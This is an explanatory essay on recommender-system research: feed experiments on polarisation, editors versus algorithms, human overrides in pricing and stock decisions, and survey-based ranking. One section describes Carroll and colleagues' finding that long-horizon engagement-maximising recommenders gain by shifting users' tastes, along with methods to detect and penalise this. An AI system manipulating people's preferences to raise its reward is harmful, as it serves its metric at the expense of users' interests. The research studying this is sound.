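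Political posts made up 13.5% of participants' Facebook feeds in 2020, but about half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected from X. Piccardi and colleagues also excluded people whose feeds contained little politics. Definitions of a political post vary, but the gap between the platforms is large enough that the same change in ranking would probably matter more on X, because it would affect more political posts.

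Duration alone doesn't explain why the results differ, since an effect appeared after seven days on X but not after three months on Facebook. But even six months is short compared with the years many people have spent on these platforms.

These experiments also changed what scattered individuals saw, but not what their friends, politicians or journalists posted. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed everyone's feed, but their experiment couldn't test this. Feeds also may not be the main cause of American polarisation. It was rising long before social media, and between 1996 and 2012 it grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet.

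### When changing tastes pays

A recommender may influence people as a side effect of showing them posts they will click on. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that some systems also have an incentive to change people's tastes. A short-term, or "myopic", system chooses whatever suits the user now, but reinforcement learning, which companies including YouTube and Meta have worked on, can train a system to maximise engagement over a long period. Such a system can increase engagement by moving people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy, even if nobody at the company intends this.

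One way to make people easier to satisfy is to make them more predictable. In Carroll and colleagues' model, a person's chance of choosing an item rises with how well it suits her:

P(choose x) ∝ e^(β × fit of x)

The number β measures how consistently Ana picks what suits her best. Suppose she chooses between two videos, with fits of 1 and 0, and engagement equals the fit of the video she chooses. If β is 1, she picks the better match 73% of the time, so her average engagement is 0.73. If β is 4, she picks it 98% of the time, so her average engagement is 0.98.

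Suppose that a run of five less suitable videos, worth 0.5 each in engagement, would turn Ana into a devoted fan of disaster footage and raise her β from 1 to 4. A short-term system would not show them, because each one lowers immediate engagement. But over ten videos, showing them first yields 5 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.98 = 7.4, against 7.3 for leaving her tastes alone. Each further video adds about 0.25 to the lead, so a system that maximises total engagement would change her tastes.

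Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users whose tastes drifted towards whatever they expected the feed to satisfy. They scored each system by the users' tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. The third system in the table was trained to score well on all three:

| Tastes used to score engagement | Short-term system | Long-term system | Long-term system trained on all three |
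|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term system performed best when judged by users' current tastes, the only ones that ordinary engagement data reflects. Judged by their original tastes, its recommendations had slightly negative value. The third system avoided most of the shift in tastes but got about 30% less engagement than the long-term system. The short-term system also changed users' tastes, though less, so shortening the time horizon wouldn't remove the problem.

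A platform can't observe its users' true tastes directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer those tastes from past choices and predict how a new recommender would change them. Its estimates were sometimes quite inaccurate, but they still ranked the trained systems in the right order. In principle, a company could use such a model to check a recommender before launch.

Deciding which changes are bad is harder. Recommendations that lead someone to love jazz also change her tastes, and she may be grateful. Penalising a system for moving her away from her original tastes would discourage that too. Carroll and colleagues propose using random recommendations to estimate roughly how tastes would develop naturally, but acknowledge that this method will sometimes penalise harmless systems.

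The researchers deliberately built a simulation in which manipulation was advantageous, and they say this will not be true of every real setting. When they wrote, nobody had measured how much such unwanted influence occurs in practice.

Evidence from real people covers only parts of the theory. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) describes laboratory experiments in which people's ratings of a television show moved towards a predicted rating that the researchers had made up. This shows that a recommendation can change what people say they like, at least for a short time. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment comes closer to showing a lasting change, because people followed new accounts that kept supplying their feeds. But it doesn't show that X's system gained by making its users more conservative, or that users would have kept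 their new views if those accounts had disappeared.

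## Do editors, stylists and managers improve on the algorithm's choices?

Ranking by past behaviour can narrow what people see, so a platform might do better to leave some choices to its staff. The best test of this idea ran on a large German news site for more than 20 weeks, from December 2017 to May 2018. Either an editor or a personalised algorithm chose one of the articles on the homepage, and researchers compared the clicks. *The Editor and the Algorithm* describes the experiment, first as a working paper (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) and then in a revised version (Peukert, Sen and Claussen, 2024).

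### The fourth article on the page

The site had over 20 million visitors a month and earned most of its money from advertising. Its homepage listed about 80 articles at a time, which an editor had chosen and arranged in the same order for everyone. Each time someone opened the homepage, they were randomly shown either the editor's version or one in which the algorithm picked an article to move into fourth place and left the rest in the editor's order. The fourth slot received about 3% of the site's clicks.

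The algorithm used a method that Google engineers had developed for Google News. It sorted articles into fine-grained categories and estimated how likely each reader was to click on each category, based on her past clicks and on what other readers were clicking at the time. It showed her an article from the category with the highest estimate. For a reader with no history, it relied entirely on other people's clicks. The article it chose had typically been ten places further down the page.

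Whether the algorithm or the editor did better on average depends on how the average is calculated. Across all visits, the slot got 1.1% fewer clicks when the algorithm filled it. But when Claussen and colleagues compared the same reader's visits under each, the algorithm got 3.75% more clicks. The slot drew 2.7 clicks per hundred visits, so that is about one extra click per thousand visits.

The researchers emphasise the 3.75% because it accounts for differences between readers, but this comparison leaves out anyone who visited only once and gives more weight to frequent visitors, about whom the algorithm had the most data. The random draw had already made the simple comparison fair, so the 1.1% loss is the better guide to what would have happened if the site had let the algorithm fill the slot on every visit. The 2024 article also concludes that the algorithm can outperform the editor on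 average.

Claussen and colleagues estimated the value of full automation by applying the 3.75% gain to all of the site's 120 million monthly clicks. They got about $18,000 a month in extra advertising revenue, compared with $7,200 for a data scientist's salary and benefits. The estimate assumes the same gain for every slot and every visitor, which is doubtful because the slot they tested lost clicks when all visits are counted.

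### When the editor did better

The algorithm's results depended heavily on how much data it had about a reader. The editor's choice got more clicks from people with up to three earlier visits. The algorithm did better from around five visits, and for readers with 50 visits it got 18.5% more clicks than the editor, but more history than that made little difference. The algorithm needed only a modest record, since the median reader had 16 earlier visits, but on a site with many casual visitors it would often have too little data to choose well, which is known as the cold-start problem.

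The algorithm's performance also depended on the reader's tastes. It matched the editor even without personal data for people whose reading was close to the average. For people with unusual tastes, it did worse than the editor at first and improved a great deal as they kept visiting, but it never did as well as it did for typical readers. After the site had drawn more visitors, the algorithm had more data about what others were reading, but this improved its choices only for readers close to the average.

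A programming mistake showed how quickly the data went out of date. Someone had written the year 2017 into the code, so from 1 to 6 January 2018 the algorithm received no new personal data and relied on what it had from December. During those six days, the slot got 11% fewer clicks under the algorithm than under the editor. The gap widened each day, though it was smaller for readers with long histories.

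The editor also did better when the news was surprising. While Germany was negotiating a coalition government in early 2018, the algorithm got fewer clicks than the editor on political articles in the slot on days with unexpected developments. The results were much the same for sports articles when German athletes won gold medals at the Winter Olympics. More generally, the algorithm did significantly worse relative to the editor on days when interest in a category was unusually high.

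More experienced editors did better against the algorithm than less experienced ones, according to a Carnegie Mellon University press release, *Algorithmic recommendation technology or human curation?* (Kizielewicz, 2023).

### One good choice for everybody, or many personal ones

Peukert and colleagues attribute these results to the different information available to the algorithm and the editor. The algorithm has detailed data on individual readers, but only on their past clicks on one site. An editor can draw on years of experience and on information that no log contains, such as a phone call from a reporter at the coalition talks, but she has to make the same choice for every reader.

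An invented example shows how this can produce all of the patterns above. Suppose half of a site's readers prefer politics and half prefer sport. On an ordinary day, a reader has a 6% chance of clicking on a story from her favourite category and a 2% chance of clicking on one from the other. The editor can spot better stories, which raise each of these chances by one percentage point, but must show every reader the same one. If it is about politics, 7% of the politics readers and 3% of the sports readers click, for an average of 5%. The algorithm can choose a category for each reader, but it cannot distinguish a good story from an average one.

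On the day the parties reach a deal, everyone has a 10% chance of clicking on the story about it:

| Reader and day | Chance that the algorithm picks her favourite category | Clicks on the editor's choice | Clicks on the algorithm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| New reader, ordinary day | 50% | 5% | 4% |
| Reader with a few visits, ordinary day | 75% | 5% | 5% |
| Regular reader, ordinary day | 95% | 5% | 5.8% |
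| Regular reader, day of the deal | 95% | 10% | 7.9% |

In the last row, the algorithm shows the deal to nearly all of the politics readers but gives most of the sports readers an ordinary sports story. The data about the sports readers are correct, but they don't show that for one day these readers want the same thing as everybody else.

This site would do best to use the editor's choice for new readers and on the day of the deal, and the algorithm's choice for regular readers on other days. Peukert and colleagues calculate that the best combination could raise clicks at the German site by at most 13%. A site that tried this would have to recognise a day of surprising news while it was still happening.

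The researchers also acknowledge that they tested only one algorithm at one publisher. The algorithm could choose only from articles that an editor had already put on the homepage, so even its version of the page was partly an editor's work, and the experiment can't show how it would do with everything the site published.

The experiment measured success only by clicks. Claussen and colleagues argue that the editors wanted clicks too, since the categories they favoured for the homepage also drew the most views. But an editor may place a report on a new law near the top because she thinks people should know about it, even if few will click, and by this measure her decision would be a mistake. The researchers didn't ask readers whether they were glad to have read what they clicked on.

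### What happened to variety

The algorithm narrowed what people read. Claussen and colleagues measured this with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists normally use to measure how far a few companies dominate a market. To calculate it for a reader, they took the percentage of her clicks that went to each category, squared each percentage and added up the squares. Someone who reads only sport scores 100² = 10,000, and someone who divides her clicks equally between sport and politics scores 50² + 50² = 5,000.

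For clicks on the fourth slot, the algorithm raised readers' scores by 6%, from an average of around 7,500. For someone who reads only two categories, this is like going from an 85%/15% split to 88%/12%. The average was probably already high because most people clicked on the slot only a few times, and anyone with a single click scores 10,000. The narrowing increased as people made more visits and was stronger for those who had read a narrow range of topics before the experiment.

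Other comparisons of editors and algorithms give conflicting results on variety. *Beyond Optimizing for Clicks* (2020) reports that a news recommender's lists were more diverse, more surprising and changed more often than those chosen by editors. The researchers then adjusted the recommender to favour articles that kept the list changing, a quality that editors valued. Readers' habits shifted in that direction and the recommendations stayed as accurate, so a newsroom can build some of its values into the ranking instead of choosing each article by hand.

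In *Auditing News Curation Systems*, Bandy and Diakopoulos (2019) compared two months of stories from two sections of Apple News, Top Stories, which editors chose, and Trending Stories, which an algorithm chose. The editors drew more evenly on a wider range of sources. They also chose more news about policy and international events, while the algorithm chose more about celebrities and entertainment.

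These results can all be right because the studies measured different things. The German researchers counted the topics that each person clicked on, while Bandy and Diakopoulos counted the sources that the app displayed. The algorithms also differed, as Trending Stories was barely personalised and mostly showed everyone the same popular items. An editor will offer more variety than a list of the most popular stories, but may offer less than a system that gives each reader something different.

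### Predicting what a friend finds funny

Editors choose for strangers, so a fairer test of human judgement would be how well people choose for someone they know. Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested this with jokes in *Making sense of recommendations*. A sense of humour is hard to put into numbers, and friends have had years to learn each other's.

In one study, 61 pairs of people visiting a Chicago museum together rated the same 12 jokes. Each person then saw four of her partner's ratings and predicted the other eight. People predicted fairly well, but an algorithm did better, according to a column by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in Valley News (2016). The algorithm used ratings from 454 people to work out how someone's ratings of any four jokes relate to her ratings of the rest.

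An algorithm had a modest advantage over people in a study of 75 pairs, most of whom had known each other for more than five years. It correctly picked the jokes that people found funniest 61% of the time, compared with 57% for people, according to *It's No Joke*, a summary of the research.

The contest also suited the algorithm because hundreds of people had already rated the jokes it was tested on. It could not have made a useful prediction about a joke that nobody had rated, whereas a friend could have read the joke and guessed. The friends had not seen how other participants rated the jokes, so some of the algorithm's advantage may have come from having data on which jokes most people like, rather than from predicting one person's taste better. This distinction matters little for a platform, which has such data for most of its items.

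Yeomans and colleagues also found that people were reluctant to rely on the recommender even though it was more accurate, partly because they believed it was easier to understand how a person chooses recommendations. A friend, for example, can explain that she chose a joke because you like puns.

This aversion may not affect what people click on. Claussen and colleagues showed 1,413 German internet users a list of six news articles and varied only the label on the fourth. Some people saw a label saying that an editor had chosen it, others saw "Recommended for you", and others saw no label. The labels made no detectable difference to clicks. But clicking on a headline takes almost no effort, and people may care more about who chose something when they have to spend money or an evening on it.

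### When buyers overrule the software

The best experiments on overrides test whether managers can recognise an algorithm's bad decisions about stock and prices. They don't show whether an employee could improve the choice of videos in Ana's feed, which is a matter of personal taste.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, worked with an American chain of replacement car parts stores whose software flagged poorly selling products for removal. Its forecasts drew on local car registrations, the weather and each product's history, among other things. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, the company's buyers rejected more than half of the software's suggestions and kept the products.

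The researchers ran a 12-month experiment covering more than 30,000 products. A random selection of stores ignored the buyers' overrides and followed the software, while other stores followed the overrides. The stores that followed the overrides were 5.77% less profitable.

But for products in their growth stage, which were still new to the market, the overrides raised profitability by more than 23%. They reduced it for established and declining products, which made up the vast majority. New parts have little sales history for the software to learn from, but the buyers could also learn from manufacturers. During a car's warranty period, its owner usually gets replacement parts from a dealer, who buys them directly from the manufacturer, so the manufacturer sees early on which parts are failing. The researchers learned in interviews that buyers often discuss such things with their suppliers.

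The experiment did not test this explanation directly, but later research at an American car-parts chain fits it. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a field experiment by Kesavan and other colleagues (2025) in which staff could adjust the forecasts that went into the stock-ordering software. The staff's adjustments raised profits by 4.92% on average. They helped most with products that had high margins, little sales history or a large supplier.

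The two experiments also involved different decisions, so they can't establish that people should correct an algorithm's inputs and leave its output alone. In one, buyers chose whether to keep a product that was already selling poorly, and in the other, staff helped decide how much to order.

### Discounts at Zalando

The online fashion retailer Zalando has tested whether a company can tell good overrides from bad ones in advance. Each week, its algorithm sets a discount of 0 to 70% for each product in each country. Category managers, who specialise in a type of clothing, can then lower the price further. They follow trends that may not yet show up in sales data, but they apply the same discount in every country because an average category has about 39,000 products and setting prices country by country would be a lot of work.

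Suppose a coat sells well at full price in Sweden and hardly at all in Spain. A manager who takes 30% off everywhere may clear the Spanish stock, but she also gives a discount to Swedish customers who would have paid full price. Like the German editor, she may know something that isn't in the data, but she makes one choice for many different cases.

Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, ran two field experiments in which Zalando blocked managers' discounts on randomly selected products. They first ranked the discounts by comparing the profit margins that the company's models predicted at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price. The first experiment covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries for 15 days and blocked only discounts from the lower-ranked half. The second covered 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked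 every discount in the treated group.

The table shows what blocking did to products that the managers had wanted to discount:

| Discounts blocked | Price | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: worse half | +30% | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment: all | +14% | −39% | −38% | −13% (could be chance) |
| Second experiment: worse half | +14% | −27% | −21% | +11% (could be chance) |
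| Second experiment: better half | +14% | −50% | −51% | −32% |

The 237% figure is so large because it is a percentage of a small number. When the researchers split those products into two groups by prediction quality, one group would have made a loss at the managers' prices and the other a profit, and the two largely cancelled out. The second experiment is a better guide. It blocked discounts of the same predicted quality as part of a larger test, and profit on those products rose by 11%, with a plausible range from a fall of about 9% to a rise of about 30%.

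The clearest finding from the second experiment is that blocking the managers' better discounts cut profit on those products by about a third. Since blocking all the discounts had no reliable effect on profit, Huelden and colleagues recommend using the predictions as a filter, so that managers can still intervene but the company blocks discounts that are likely to lose money. They didn't test this arrangement as a whole in the second experiment, but the results for each half support it.

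The results warrant caution because three of the four researchers worked for Zalando and both experiments lasted only about two weeks. Clothes that don't sell at full price in March may need a much larger discount in May, which such a short test would miss. Sales and profit also moved in opposite directions in the first experiment, so a manager whose goal was to clear stock could call the same discounts a success.

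Overrides can also affect the algorithm's later choices. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), a consultancy's summary of research by Maxime Cohen and others, notes that managers who change prices also change the demand data that the algorithm uses to update its recommendations. Similarly, if TikTok staff push a video to millions of people, as they did with "heating", the resulting views could make the video look more popular than it otherwise would. An engineer could avoid this by marking those views in the log and leaving them out of the training data.

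### Stylists who choose from a shortlist

At Stitch Fix, an American company that sends customers boxes of clothes, software ranks the stock by how well each item is likely to suit a customer, and a stylist chooses what goes in the box. If the customer has written that she needs something for an outdoor wedding in October, the stylist can take that into account. The customer buys what she likes and returns the rest.

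This arrangement avoids the German editor's main disadvantage because a stylist chooses for one person at a time. Shops can afford it because a box of clothes brings in far more money than a single video in a feed. A stylist who earns $18 an hour and spends ten minutes on a box costs the shop $3, which it can recover from one sale.

Stitch Fix presents its stylists and software as working better together than either would alone, but no controlled comparison appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell how much the stylists' choices contribute. The company could test this by sending randomly chosen customers boxes filled by the software alone, then checking whether they kept less or were less likely to order again than other customers.

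Stylists might also increase sales without choosing better clothes. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a field experiment by Yang and colleagues (2025) on financial advice from an AI system. Involving a human adviser did not change the quality of the advice, but it made customers more willing to follow it, especially for riskier investments. Customers might likewise trust a dress more because a person picked it, even if the software would have sent the same one.

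### Why adding a person often makes decisions worse

Research on other kinds of decisions gives little reason to assume that a person and an algorithm will do better together than either would alone. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a review by Hemmer and colleagues (2021) of 53 articles that measured the performance of people alone, an algorithm alone, and people with the algorithm's help. People with help did best in only 16. A meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that, on average, combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone, with the losses concentrated in decision-making tasks.

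Judging the combination of person and algorithm against the better of the two alone is a demanding standard. If doctors diagnose 70% of cases correctly alone and 75% with an algorithm's help, the algorithm has improved their work. But if the algorithm alone would have been right 80% of the time, the combination counts as a loss. This is the right comparison for a platform whose recommender already runs without staff, because the question there is whether adding a person would improve on the algorithm.

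McLaughlin and Spiess separate the result of a combined system into two parts, which can be written like this for overrides:

result with overrides = result of the algorithm alone + Σ (result of the person's choice − result of the algorithm's choice)

The sum includes only cases where the person disagrees with the algorithm, so even an expert who always agrees with it does not improve its choices.

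She also doesn't have to be right most of the time. If a good override gains G, a bad one loses L, and a share s of her overrides are good, then overriding pays when:

s × G > (1 − s) × L, or s > L / (G + L)

Suppose an editor promotes stories that the algorithm has ranked low. If each success gains 300 readers and each failure loses 100, she needs to be right more than 25% of the time to gain readers overall. If each failure loses 300, she needs to be right more than half the time. The threshold applies only to the rankings she overrides, so an editor who is usually worse than the algorithm can still improve the result if she intervenes only where her judgement is better.

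People often find it hard to judge how far to adjust an algorithm's prediction. Experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) studied "naive advice weighting", which means combining one's own estimate with the algorithm's in the same proportion every time. Suppose an algorithm predicts that a shop will sell 100 umbrellas, the manager predicts 200, and she always goes halfway, to 150. If she has just heard that a rival shop is closing, 200 may be right and her forecast is too low. If she only has a feeling about the weather, which the algorithm already takes into account, her forecast is too high.

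Balakrishnan and colleagues found that it helped to tell people which information the algorithm uses. A manager who disagrees with the algorithm can then check whether it already takes her reason into account. At Zalando, category managers said in interviews that they distrusted the algorithm because it lacked transparency, which may also explain some of their worse discounts.

Overconfidence is another reason people override too often. In a hiring experiment by Dargnies and colleagues (2024), 34% of managers delegated the decision to an algorithm. When the researchers told managers how well their own choices had turned out, the share rose to 50%. A newsroom could likewise record each editor's overrides and show her which kinds had worked.

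### What a person needs in order to help

The most important condition is that the person has relevant information the algorithm lacks. The car-parts buyers had it for new products, and the German editor had it on days of surprising news. In both cases the algorithm had little or no data on what was about to happen. A company can often detect this lack of data in advance by counting a reader's visits, seeing how long an item has been on sale, or checking when the data last arrived. It could then send only those cases to its staff.

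The information also has to apply to everyone the decision affects. News that the coalition parties have reached a deal helps an editor choose for millions of people, because nearly all of them will be interested for the same reason, but a coat going out of fashion in Spain doesn't justify a discount in Sweden. Human curation works best when one judgement is right for a large group, or when each decision is valuable enough for someone to consider the individual, as a stylist does.

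Designers can also build the algorithm around the person who uses it. McLaughlin and Spiess ran an online experiment in which each participant made 25 hiring decisions in an invented scenario, with advice from a randomly assigned algorithm. The most successful algorithm was designed on the assumption that people would follow its advice only when they were unsure. People who used it made better decisions than people without advice, and better decisions than any algorithm made alone. McLaughlin and Spiess recommend designing such systems by learning from people's mistakes, so that the advice concentrates on cases they tend to get wrong.

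Wang and colleagues (2025), whose work the special issue also describes, ran a field experiment on loan applications in which people and an algorithm together did better than either alone in all four arrangements tested. People added the most when they noticed inconsistencies in the algorithm's recommendations and overrode them. A music editor could look for similar inconsistencies in a recommender's output, such as a lullaby in a running playlist.

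An editor could spot that lullaby without knowing anything about the listener. She would have much more trouble spotting Ana's flood videos, because they fit everything in the log and she has no more information than the algorithm does about why Ana watched the first one.

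## Do human ratings and surveys improve what is ranked?

A platform could ask Ana why she watched the flood report. It can't ask every viewer about every video, so it relies mostly on a model's predictions of how people would answer. It can also use a model to predict how paid raters would judge millions of videos.

### From thousands of answers to billions of rankings

Bakhshi and colleagues describe how a large social media platform put survey questions in its video feed in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025. The platform asked about randomly chosen videos, including ones people had skipped, because a survey about only finished videos would miss many of the bad ones. People gave 63,708 answers to the question about how likely they were to come back for more posts like the one they had just seen.

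The researchers then trained a model on these answers. They counted "likely" and "very likely" as a yes and "unlikely" and "very unlikely" as a no, and they left out neutral answers. The model estimates p, the chance that a user would say yes, from things the platform knows about every user and video, such as the video's topic and the predicted chance of a like. The ranking uses p in three ways:

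- If p is above 0.76, the video's score rises by a fixed amount, α.
- If p is below 0.38, the score falls by β × (0.38 − p).
- If p is in between, the score stays the same.

The researchers set these thresholds so that about 80% of the boosted videos would get a yes and about 60% of the demoted videos would get a no. About 40% of demotions would therefore be mistakes, but the penalty is small for videos just below the threshold.

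Suppose an app used this formula with the question "Was this video worth your time?", and its basic score was the predicted chance of a click. With α at 0.05 and β at 0.5, Ana's feed would change like this:

| Video | Predicted click | Predicted "worth my time" | Adjustment | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You won't believe how this star looks now" | 0.30 | 0.08 | −0.5 × 0.30 = −0.15 | 0.15 |
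| Pasta recipe | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 |
| How to prune roses | 0.17 | 0.85 | +0.05 | 0.22 |

The celebrity video drops from first place to last, although the app still expects Ana to click on it more than on the others. This can happen even if Ana has never answered a survey herself.

Predictions of people's survey answers are often weak. At one platform in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the correlation between predicted and actual answers was typically about 0.2. If half of all videos were worth people's time and the model marked half as worthwhile, a correlation of 0.2 would mean that it classified about 60% of videos correctly, compared with about 50% by guessing. Such a model is a poor guide to any one video, but it could still improve a feed of several hundred. Several platforms also found that the same model worked better on some subjects than others, for example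 better on cats than on politics, or the reverse.

Meta trained a model on its survey of Reels viewers to identify their true interests. *Meta's New Reels Algorithm Prioritises "True Interest" Over Engagement* (Lakhani, 2026) reports that the model was right 63.2% of the time, compared with 48.3% for Meta's older rules of thumb. More than a third of the videos that the new model marked as true interests still did not match viewers' interests.

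### What YouTube and Facebook have disclosed

In *On YouTube's recommendation system*, YouTube says that views immediately fell by 20% when it added watch time to its ranking in 2012. It later began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, because people regret some of what they watch. It counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". A model predicts the ratings other viewers would give, and engineers test it on ratings it was not trained on.

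For news and science, YouTube uses outside evaluators as well as viewers' ratings because, as the company points out, someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. The evaluators judge whether videos are authoritative or "borderline", meaning close to breaking YouTube's rules. They consider the speaker's reputation and whether the video is inaccurate, intolerant or potentially harmful, among other things. Each video they assess gets about nine opinions, according to YouGov. YouTube trains a model to imitate these judgements and applies it to every video on the site.

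After YouTube began using raters' judgements to demote borderline videos in 2019, people in the United States spent 70% less time watching the ones it recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. A small group of raters can change what millions of people watch. The drop is not evidence that the raters were right, but YouTube says that most viewers in its surveys did not want these recommendations.

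Facebook instead paid ordinary users to assess their own feeds. MarTech's *Facebook Is Using Humans To Improve News Feed Quality* reports that the panel started in August 2014 with 30 people in Knoxville, Tennessee, and grew to 600 across the country, who each worked four hours a day. SFist (2016) reports that Facebook later recruited a demographically representative sample. The company also surveyed tens of thousands of people a day. Facebook's *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories* (2015) gives the example of hoaxes, which attract many comments and reshares even though people say they would rather see other posts. Facebook began ranking viral posts lower when a significant number of people said they didn't prefer them.

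In 2020 Facebook asked users a broader question, whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and found that posts seen by many people were more likely to be "bad". Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, report that engineers then trained a model to predict which posts users would call "bad" and demoted those posts. People saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. The engineers then demoted a larger set of posts less strongly, which left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds but did not reduce visits. Facebook adopted this second version.

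### Losing activity now to keep people later

Facebook's first version might have reduced engagement less than it seemed to, because people can take months to respond to a better feed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment in which Facebook switched off some of its quality scores for a random group of users, including those that detect clickbait and pages full of advertisements. After one month, posts got about 0.4% more views in this group. After two years, the group was less active than other users.

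YouTube saw the same reversal when it demoted tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and risen above a comparison group's. A company that tested either change for only two weeks would have concluded that improving quality reduces activity. Workshop participants generally believed that many kinds of quality scores significantly increase retention, meaning more people keep using the service.

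There was less evidence for surveys about individual posts. Several platforms said at the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but that others did not. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this.

Bakhshi and colleagues have since published results from a 14-day experiment, in which their ranking raised the number of sessions per user by 0.03%, or three extra sessions in every 10,000. It also cut "Not interested" responses by 2.6% and reported content by 1.4%. Answers to their question about returning raised the accuracy of predictions of who would come back the next day from 78% to 83%, while "worth your time" answers did not help. But the question about returning concerns the same behaviour that the company wants to increase. The researchers acknowledge that two weeks is too short to establish lasting value to users.

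Other companies' tests have been even shorter. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* reports a seven-day test on 5.1% of a short-video platform's main traffic, in which a ranking trained on questionnaire answers increased watch time and satisfied answers. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) reports that correcting for bias in satisfaction data increased watch time, likes and return visits in seven-day tests. These three metrics measure behaviour, so the gains don't show that viewers were more satisfied, although the paper lists them as satisfaction metrics.

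Surveys have not become standard, despite these gains. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that their use as signals for recommendation was "far from pervasive".

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Most of these experiments measured benefits to the platform, but the Prosocial Ranking Challenge invited researchers to design rankings that would benefit society. It received 21 entries. Stray and colleagues tested five rankings: three winning entries and two they chose themselves. About 1,400 people used each ranking, and about 2,700 kept the normal feeds.

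Some of the designs draw on a finding, also reported by Cunningham and colleagues, that posts tend to be of higher quality when people who usually disagree both respond well to them. Ranking by this shared approval is called bridging.

In the table, the effects on polarisation and on people's reported experience of the platforms are in standard deviations. A negative number means less polarisation or a worse experience. The last two columns show the change in daily use. An asterisk marks effects that chance is unlikely to explain.

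| Ranking | What it did | Polarisation | Experience | Facebook | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | −18 s | +9 s |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowered insults and outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | −22 s* | +29 s* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −27 s* | +21 s* |
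| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 | +4 s | −30 s* |
| Add News | Added news from 95 credible outlets | −0.044* | −0.068* | −23 s* | +11 s |

The two rankings that reordered posts used models trained on people's ratings of 11,973 online comments, and Add News chose its outlets from the reliability lists of two ratings organisations. Add News reduced polarisation as much as any other ranking, but it made people's experience worse. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that more news about the other party may be depressing, or that the designs needed testing with users first. Add News also didn't detectably improve people's knowledge of the news.

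None of the rankings had a detectable effect on well-being. The estimated average effect was close to zero, and the true effect is unlikely to be larger than about 0.04 standard deviations in either direction.

The effects on use are harder to summarise. Stray and colleagues report that, across all five rankings, people spent 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. These figures nearly match the paper's separate results for the two reordering designs alone. A simple average of the five effects on X is an increase of only 8 seconds, so the reported 19-second increase may be too high. The individual results still show that changing a feed for social reasons doesn't always reduce its use.

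The researchers contacted more than 250,000 people to recruit 9,386 participants, and only 3,739 completed the final survey. Dropout was similar in every group, which makes comparisons between groups more trustworthy, but people who kept the software installed may differ from most users. The software also worked only on desktop computers. Members of the team are now building open-source feeds of this kind for users of the social network Bluesky.

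### Who answers, and what they are asked

Low response rates matter most when the people who answer differ from those who don't. Suppose a company surveys 1,000 frequent users of its video app and 1,000 occasional ones. Of the frequent users, 80% think their videos are worth the time and 10% answer. Of the occasional users, 40% think so and 2% answer. The company gets 120 answers, of which 88 are positive, and concludes that 73% of its users are satisfied, when the true figure is 60%.

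The remedy is the same as for position bias. The app can count each frequent user's answer ten times and each occasional user's answer 50 times, which brings the estimate back to 60%. Bakhshi and colleagues weight their survey answers for non-response, and so does Meta. But a platform can weight only by things it knows, such as age or past activity. If people answer mostly when a video has annoyed them, weighting by age won't help.

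The wording of survey questions also affects the answers. Workshop participants said that people rarely give anything below four on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is a low bar. YouTube has therefore used a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding" to separate good videos from excellent ones. Platforms get different answers when they ask whether a post makes someone angry than when they ask whether it would make other people angry.

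### When raters are right about a post but wrong for its readers

In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) tested a browser extension that, for six weeks, hid posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit if a model predicted that more than a third of raters would call them toxic. The experiment had 664 participants, including those in comparison groups.

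Hiding toxic posts worsened people's mental health. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations (plausible range about 0.05 to 0.25), and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding the same number of posts at random had no such effect. People also became lonelier, and the harm was greater for those whose feeds contained more posts from peers. The researchers suggest that hiding toxic posts removed some of what people's friends and political allies were talking about.

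The raters may have been right that these posts were rude, but people weren't necessarily better off without them. Stray and colleagues found no change in well-being when they moved toxic posts down the feed, perhaps because people could still scroll to them. Hiding such posts can also cost a platform money. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) found in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* that hiding toxic posts reduced the time people spent on social media and the number of advertisements they saw.

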